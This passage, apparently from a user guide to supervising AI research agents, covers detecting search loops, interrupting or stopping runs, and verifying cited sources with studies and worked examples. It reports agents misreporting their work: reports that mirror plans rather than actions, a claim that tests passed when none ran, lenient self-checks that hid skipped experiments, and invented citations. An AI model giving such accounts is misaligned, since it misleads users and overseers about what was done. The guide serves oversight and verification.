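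A user can keep a rough log by hand, noting every few minutes how many new pages the agent has opened, which facts it has added and which parts of the question remain unanswered. If two checks in a row show new searches but no new facts, the user should read the queries.

### Why progress summaries can hide a loop

Many progress displays show too little detail to reveal repetition. For *InterDeepResearch* (2026), Pan, Jiang and colleagues interviewed eight frequent users of research agents and watched them work. Three of the eight had trouble understanding the overall state of the research. A user of OpenAI's agent could see that it was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for. On a display like that, searches 3 to 6 might all appear as "Looking into how the light was funded". Each line would be accurate, but the user couldn't tell that the queries were nearly the same.

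Summaries written by the agent leave out even more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in more than 5,000 sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims. But the reports were also misleading, because the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

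A research agent that planned to search newspapers and then archives could likewise give the impression that it had searched both when it had spent the whole run on one query. This is an inference, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied finished coding work, not progress messages during research. They also found reports in which agents claimed results without taking the action needed to get them. In one, the agent said that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched through the test files.

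Full traces have the opposite problem, since they contain so much that people miss what matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three noticed.

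The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only suggestive, but people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant liked the list because it showed what the agent had failed to find, which a user also needs to know to spot a loop.

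In the third study, a new display based on that list helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original display. A better display may therefore save users time without making them much more likely to notice an error.

### What people do when they supervise agents

The largest study of interruptions, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is mostly about coding. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with 750 sessions behind them also let Claude act without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

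Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder reported the same figures under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervised the agent.

Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. That group could include loops, but Anthropic doesn't count them separately. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons.

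Users who approve each action are unlikely to catch a loop, because each query looks harmless on its own. They also may not read the requests closely. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company suspects that many do so by reflex, though it cited the figure to justify a new default with fewer requests.

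In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used a web agent to complete 400 tasks, such as finding flights or looking up prices. When the agent kept repeating invalid or redundant actions, participants took over for a few steps to get it moving again. They also stepped in when it chose the wrong thing, ignored a preference or couldn't operate a page.

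Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. The first almost never intervened, the second stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and the third often traded control with the agent. The fourth intervened selectively and earlier, and consistently returned control to the agent. This last approach seems best suited to a search loop because a short, early correction wastes the least work, but the researchers did not compare the groups' results.

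These tasks took fewer than nine steps on average, so a person could easily watch every step. A research agent may make 80 searches, and few people will watch them all. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran. For a long run, it is more realistic to check after the first few minutes and then at regular intervals.

Software cannot yet reliably decide for the user when to interrupt. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would interrupt an agent. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same score as always predicting that nobody would interrupt, though it did predict some of the interruptions.

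Frequent checks don't help if the user looks at the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. For a search loop, the useful evidence is whether the last few searches changed the answer, which a user can't learn from reading the latest page, however carefully.

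### Responses from mildest to strongest

| Response | When it fits | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a status report | The display is too vague to show whether there is a loop | A short delay, and the agent's account may be incomplete |
| Supply a missing fact, name or source | The agent is looking in the wrong place or using the wrong words | A mistaken hint can send it off course |
| Narrow the task | One part is blocked, or the agent has drifted | The report will leave something out |
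| Require an answer from what it has found | Most of the question has an answer, or time is short | The agent may guess to fill the gaps |
| Pause | The user needs time to check a page or make a decision | The run takes longer, and resuming may cost more |
| Stop | The agent ignores corrections, or costs are rising quickly | Unsaved work, and any source the agent was about to find |

A status request should ask for facts that the user can check against the activity history, for example: "List your last five queries, the new pages each one found, and the parts of the question you still can't answer. Don't search again until I reply." A general question such as "How is it going?" can lead the agent to give a summary that hides a loop.

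If the agent is looping because it lacks information, a hint may be enough. Anthropic found that telling its agents when a tool was failing, and letting them adapt, worked surprisingly well. The user can also suggest a better method. In a scenario Pan and colleagues wrote to demonstrate their own system, a recruiter wants to find the Chinese founders in a group of start-ups. The agent searches haphazardly, so the recruiter stops it and suggests finding a complete list of the companies first. The agent finds one and works through it. Later it begins looking up companies that don't exist, and the recruiter sends it back to the list. The scenario shows how steering can work, but not how often it succeeds.

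After giving the agent a hint, the user should let it try a few searches. If it returns to the old queries, the user should narrow the task. In the lighthouse example, the user could accept the date of the conversion and drop the question of who paid, or ask the agent to look only at newspapers.

Requiring the agent to answer works best when it has already found most of what it needs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong more often than right when forced to answer. The request should therefore allow "not found" as an answer and limit citations to pages the agent has opened. Otherwise, the agent may stop searching but invent a source.

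Pausing is useful if the user wants to check a source or ask a colleague before the agent continues. With a developer account, a long pause can make resuming more expensive, because the provider's cached copy of the history may expire. The user can skip the milder responses and stop the run if the agent is spending money quickly or trying to get around a block on a website.

Interrupting also has drawbacks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests how web agents handle interruptions during long tasks, cites earlier work in which reasoning models did much worse after users interrupted them or changed the problem partway through. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) notes that supervising individual steps can correct errors but demands more mental effort. One clear message is therefore better than a series of small corrections.

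Stopping an agent too soon can lose a correct answer. Even with a limit of 20 searches, Liu and Zhu's agents would have lost 8–14% of their correct answers. The risk is greatest when the agent is still changing its approach, since the next source may be the right one, and lower when it has only been rewording the same query.

### Stopping the run and keeping the results

Controls vary by product. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the agent but keeps its history, so the user can redirect it, according to Anthropic's guide *Best practices*. Users can also rewind to an earlier point, which removes a search loop's useless results from the history. If the user has corrected the same problem more than twice, Anthropic recommends starting again with a clean history and a better prompt.

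Research products have often given users less control. One person Pan and colleagues interviewed said of an agent going off course, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". In their own system, users can press a stop button and then send new instructions. Fifteen frequent users of research agents rated its support for steering at 4.4 out of 5, but the researchers didn't test whether users caught loops sooner. Controls change quickly, so before a long run in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, it helps to check whether the product accepts messages during the run and whether stopping keeps the work so far.

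If there is time, the user should save partial results before stopping the agent. They can ask it: "Stop searching. List each page you opened, with its address and what you learned from it. Then list what you haven't found and the queries you tried." The user should copy the reply out of the chat and keep the failed queries, because a second run might otherwise repeat them. Anthropic built its research system to resume from where an error occurred, but a run the user cancels may not be recoverable.

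Sub-agents can keep working after the user has sent a correction. In Anthropic's system as of June 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish and couldn't steer them while they ran. In such a system, a message to the lead agent wouldn't affect searches already under way, and one slow sub-agent could hold up the whole run.

People who run their own agents should therefore make the harness cancel every sub-agent and refuse further tool calls, rather than rely on the lead agent to pass on the instruction. They should save any findings that sub-agents have already returned, then check the activity log or the usage meter for new calls. They should also cancel any scheduled job that would restart the agent. In the 24tv.ua story, a job like this ran up a large bill for the developer overnight.

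### What the agent should do itself

Developers' guidelines give agents some responsibility for ending or flagging their own work. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have. If Claude notices that activity keeps growing around a settled question, or that nobody knows a process is still running, Anthropic wants it to feel free to bring the work to an orderly close, or at least to get a person's attention before continuing. The first case fits over-searching better than it fits the lighthouse loop, where the question was still open. The second would apply to any agent that its user had forgotten.

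OpenAI's guidelines for how models should behave, the Model Spec, list ways to limit the consequences of mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds (OpenAI, 2025). If a user has set a search limit, staying within bounds should mean keeping to it. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves (*Our approach to the Model Spec*), so an agent shouldn't stop to ask about every uncertainty.

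Some evidence suggests that agents do pause on their own. On the most complex coding tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most often it stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include a lack of progress, but the list is incomplete and covers only coding.

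The harness may not prompt the agent to pause during a loop. Anthropic's developer documentation describes two situations in which Claude asks for a user's input: when it needs permission to use a tool and when it has a clarifying question. An agent that already has permission to search can repeat a query without asking for permission again, and it will ask a clarifying question only if it decides to.

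Even then, the agent may continue without a reply. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user's blog post, explains that Claude Code's questions can time out. Users can set the wait to 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or forever. Before leaving a long run unattended, a user has to choose whether to risk the agent sitting idle for hours or working for hours on a wrong guess.

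## How can a user check that the cited sources exist and support the claims?

A user can check that a source exists by opening the link, or an archived copy if the link fails, and by searching a catalogue for the exact title and comparing the author, year and identifier. The user can then look for the passage that supports the claim. Few people even open the link. Software can check links and titles quickly, but it flags some genuine references as fake and is less reliable for checking whether a source supports a claim. Some errors leave no sign in the finished report, so checking its references won't reveal them.

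### How often people open citations

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They collected the Overviews the following month and recorded at most three sources for each, so they will have missed some clicks, but clicking was probably still uncommon.

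Most of those people wanted a quick answer, and someone who requests a long report may have more reason to check it. But students rarely clicked the references even when their task was to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and evaluated the answers. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5, including some with less accurate references.

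Users may check citations more often as they gain experience with a tool. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied logs from Asta, which writes cited reports on scientific questions. Users clicked on the evidence behind citations 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. That is a relative increase, so the rate could still be low. The median session lasted eight minutes, and a report typically took about two minutes to generate, which leaves little time for careful checking.

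### Five steps for one reference

1. **Open the link.** It should lead to the cited work itself, not to a home page or a different article.
2. **If the link fails, look for an archived copy.** Paste the address into the Wayback Machine and read what it has, because the archive also keeps error pages. If it has no copy, go on to the title, since many real pages were never archived.
3. **Search for the exact title in a catalogue.** Put the title in quotation marks and choose a catalogue that ought to include the work, such as PubMed for a medical paper, a library catalogue for a book or a court's own database for a case. Google Scholar covers most fields, but some of its entries come only from other papers' bibliographies, so look for one that leads to the work.
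4. **Compare the authors, year and identifier.** The identifier is usually a DOI for an article or an ISBN for a book. Look it up separately and see which work it belongs to.
5. **Find the passage that supports the claim.** Search the text for a name or number from the claim, then read the paragraphs around it.

If the link opens the cited work, the user can skip the archive and the catalogue and compare the citation with the details on the page. If the full text is behind a paywall, the abstract may confirm the claim. If it doesn't, the user should mark the reference as unchecked, because they know only that the work exists.

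A mismatch at step 4 doesn't always mean that a reference is fake. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that the title is usually the most accurate part of a real reference and the DOI the least accurate, while volume and page numbers are often wrong too. The year can also differ because a paper first appeared as a preprint. A single wrong detail is therefore weak evidence that a reference was invented. In one of the reviewed studies, every invented reference in a set of NeurIPS papers had errors in more than one field, so several wrong details together are much stronger evidence.

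Users can recognise some invented references without a search. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes one credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and others with "XXXX" in place of the last digits of an identifier. Many others mix details of real papers, and users will probably have to search a catalogue to detect those.

### Four references from one report

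Suppose an agent writes a longer report on the light at Skerrin Point, with these four claims and sources:

- The electric light first shone in March 1935 (*Skerrin Gazette*, 9 March 1935).
- The harbour board paid £2,100 for it (the board's annual report for 1935).
- The old lamp burned a barrel of oil a month (E. Tarrant, *Lamps of the Skerrin Coast*, 1978, with an ISBN).
- The board received no government grant (M. Orrin, "Paying for Harbour Lights", 2004, a journal article with a DOI).

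| Step | *Gazette* | Annual report | *Lamps* | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link | Opens the news story | Error | Opens the publisher's home page | Opens the article |
| Archived copy | Not needed | A copy from 2019 | None | Not needed |
| Exact title | Not needed | In the county library's catalogue | No result anywhere | Not needed |
| Author, year, identifier | Date matches | Year and publisher match | Tarrant is a real historian, but the ISBN belongs to a book on dredging | All match |
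| Supporting passage | Describes the first night of the new light | The accounts list £2,100 for the light | No text to read | Grants were rare in the 1930s; nothing on Skerrin Point |
| Verdict | Sound | Stale link, sound source | Invented | Real, but does not support the claim |

A user who checked only links and identifiers would have rejected the annual report, the best source on the cost, and accepted both bad references. The link to *Lamps* works because the publisher's website redirects unknown addresses to its home page. The ISBN given for *Lamps* is valid but belongs to another book.

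The misuse of the journal article is harder to catch because every detail of the reference is correct. The article also makes the claim more plausible, since a harbour board in the 1930s probably wouldn't have received a grant. But the agent has turned a general statement into a fact about one lighthouse, and the user can discover this only by reading the passage.

The correction depends on the verdict. The user should replace the stale link with the archived address. They should delete the citation to *Lamps* and look for another source on the oil, because the claim could still be true. For the grant, they could change the sentence to match the article or search the board's accounts.

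### How many references to check

If a report has *N* references, *K* of them bad, and the user checks *n* at random, the chance of missing every bad one is

*P*(miss all) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top line counts the samples that contain only good references, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. With 4 bad references among 40 and a sample of 10, this simplifies to

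(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

If 4 of the 40 references in a list are bad, a user who checks 10 at random will miss all 4 about 30% of the time. Checking 20 lowers that risk to 5.3%, and checking 21 lowers it to 4.2%.

| References checked | 1 bad | 2 bad | 4 bad | 8 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 76% | 57% | 31% |
| 10 | 75% | 56% | 30% | 8% |
| 21 | 48% | 22% | 4% | 0.1% |
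| 30 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

These figures assume that the user recognises every bad reference they check and picks those references at random, for instance by numbering the list and using a random number generator. The first ten references are not a random sample and may all come from the introduction.

A random sample can help a user judge whether a report's references are generally unreliable, or whether to keep using a particular agent, but it is a poor way to find one or two errors. In the *Lancet* audit, most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. To bring the chance of missing a single bad reference below 5%, the user would have to check 39 of the 40.

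A user who plans to act on the report should first check the references whose removal would change its conclusion, such as the only source for a key figure or a surprising claim. In the lighthouse report, the annual report matters more than a source on oil consumption. If there is time, the user can then check a random sample of the rest. Finding one invented reference in the sample is a good reason to check the whole list or start again.

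### Having the agent check its own links

Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that an agent can use to test its links. It requests each address and labels it live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. It uses the Wayback Machine test from their survey to separate dead links from likely hallucinated ones.

Three models each received the program and the same 435 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could test links while they searched and wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its answer first and test the links in a second turn. All three could replace bad links and test again.

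| Model | Non-resolving links without the tool | With the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the rates in the third column are probably too low. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies to each model, another 1–2% of all its links were dead. Their detailed results for GPT-5.1 also list 1.8% of links as likely hallucinated, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6%. Even with both corrections, GPT-5.1's share of broken links would be far below its initial 16%.

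A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse. It ran the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were not live, and 48 likely hallucinated addresses remained. A harness could avoid this by deleting flagged addresses itself and limiting the number of rounds.

The experiment measured whether links worked, not whether the pages supported the answers. An agent could pass the tool's check by replacing an invented address with that of any live page on the subject, which would make the error harder to notice. So users still need to read the cited passages after an automatic link check.

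### Automatic checks that a source exists

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole reference instead of only the link. It extracts the title, authors, year, publication and identifier from a document, then looks for a match among references it has already verified. If there is none, it searches the web and reads the top results, consulting scholarly databases only if those results don't settle the question. A language model compares each detail with the evidence. An academic paper's title must match closely, but the rules allow variations in authors' names and differences between a preprint and its published version.

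The researchers tested CiteAudit and several other systems on 3,356 references from real manuscripts and scholarly records, 467 of which they had manually identified as fake. The last two columns apply the measured rates to a report with 36 genuine references and 4 fake ones.

| System | Fakes caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged | Fakes caught, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
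| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 3.1 | 17.2 |

A user would have to look up about 20 references flagged by GPTZero or GPT-5.2 to find three fakes, which is nearly as much work as checking 21 at random. CiteAudit would flag about six, and roughly four of those would be fake. Its flags become less useful as fakes become rarer. If only one reference in 100 were fake, CiteAudit would raise about five false alarms for each fake it caught.

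Shi and colleagues designed both the system and the test, so CiteAudit may do less well on references that other people collect. The other systems' results varied greatly with the material. GPT-5.2 flagged almost half of the genuine references taken from real reference lists, perhaps because these lists contain abbreviations, missing details and inconsistent formatting. It flagged none of the genuine references in a larger set, which the researchers made by altering clean catalogue records.

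In this test, "fake" also includes real papers cited with the wrong author or a slightly wrong title, so a flagged source may still exist. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a test with three possible verdicts and a separate result for each field, because a wrong title and a wrong DOI need different corrections. A tool that identifies the faulty detail is more helpful than one that only returns "fake", since it shows the user where to look.

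Asking a chatbot which references are real is not a dependable way to check them. When Shi and colleagues tried this through the models' web interfaces, the models did not reliably search, even when explicitly told to, and it was unclear where their evidence came from. A user who tries it should ask for a link to the catalogue record for each reference and open those links.

### Automatic checks that a source supports a claim

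DeepTRACE, from Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, checks support. It splits an answer into statements, downloads the text of every listed source, and has GPT-5 judge whether each source supports each statement. It then calculates

citation accuracy = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ *c*ᵢⱼ

where *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j* and *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that source supports the statement. Otherwise each is 0. The result is the share of citations that lead to a source supporting the claim.

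DeepTRACE leaves out sources it can't read, which were about 15% of addresses in its tests. For the four lighthouse references, it would skip the annual report because the link is dead. It would read the publisher's home page instead of *Lamps* and find no support on that page or in the journal article. Its score would be one in three, although a person who checked the archive would find that two of the four references hold up.

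The researchers asked nine public systems 303 questions and published the results as of August 2025. The right-hand column covers only statements relevant to the question.

| System | Citation accuracy | Statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79% | 13% |
| YouChat deep research | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 98% |
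| Gemini deep research | 50% | 54% |

The paper's table gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50%, but its text says 40%, and the makers have since updated these products, so the table is a poor guide to which one to use now. It still shows why checking citations isn't enough, because citation accuracy doesn't cover statements without a citation, and a report can contain many of those. A user should also look for important claims that have no source.

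A long source list can be misleading too. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them. DeepTRACE also finds the smallest set of sources that covers every supported statement, and a user who has that set could check those sources first.

GPT-5's judgments are too unreliable to settle whether a particular source supports a claim. Human annotators repeated 100 of the support checks, and their answers correlated with the model's at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this moderate agreement and accept it because they needed about 80,000 judgments. This level of agreement may be good enough to compare products with very different scores, but a person still needs to read the cited passage when a claim matters.

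### What the finished report cannot show

Even if every citation is sound, the agent may not have done the work it describes. The best evidence comes from scientific papers written by agents, where researchers could compare each paper with its code and logs. For Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Nine agents attempted all 15, running the experiments and writing up the results. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check:

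- 90 didn't match their own code.
- 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.
- 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

A paper could have several of these defects, and one failed checklist item was enough to fail it. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also powered the agent with the highest pass rate (11 of 15 papers). A different judge might have been more lenient. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second model regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the first. Even if passes doubled across the whole set, from 21 to 42, more than two thirds of the papers would still fail.

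Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs and found that the agents' own checks were too lenient in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a checking program based on that schedule, and the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. An agent that checks its references against its own notes could similarly confirm every source in the notes but miss a claim that never had one.

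Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A test that looked only for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these errors. A person who searches a cited page for a figure could be misled in the same way. If the user finds "£2,100" in the harbour board's accounts, they still need to check that it is the cost of the light and not of a new breakwater.

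Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number with the possible sources. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and people could trace most of the others too. A reference that a user or a tool fails to verify may also be genuine, so it is best labeled "unchecked" until someone has looked further.

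These papers report experiments, so their failure rate doesn't show how often a research agent's citations are wrong. But like the papers, a cited report leaves out most of the work behind it. An agent could claim to have searched five databases after searching one, or omit a source it read that contradicts its conclusion, and every reference could still pass all five steps. A user who has the trace can check the report against the searches and page openings recorded there. Without the trace, they can still search for evidence against the main conclusion themselves.
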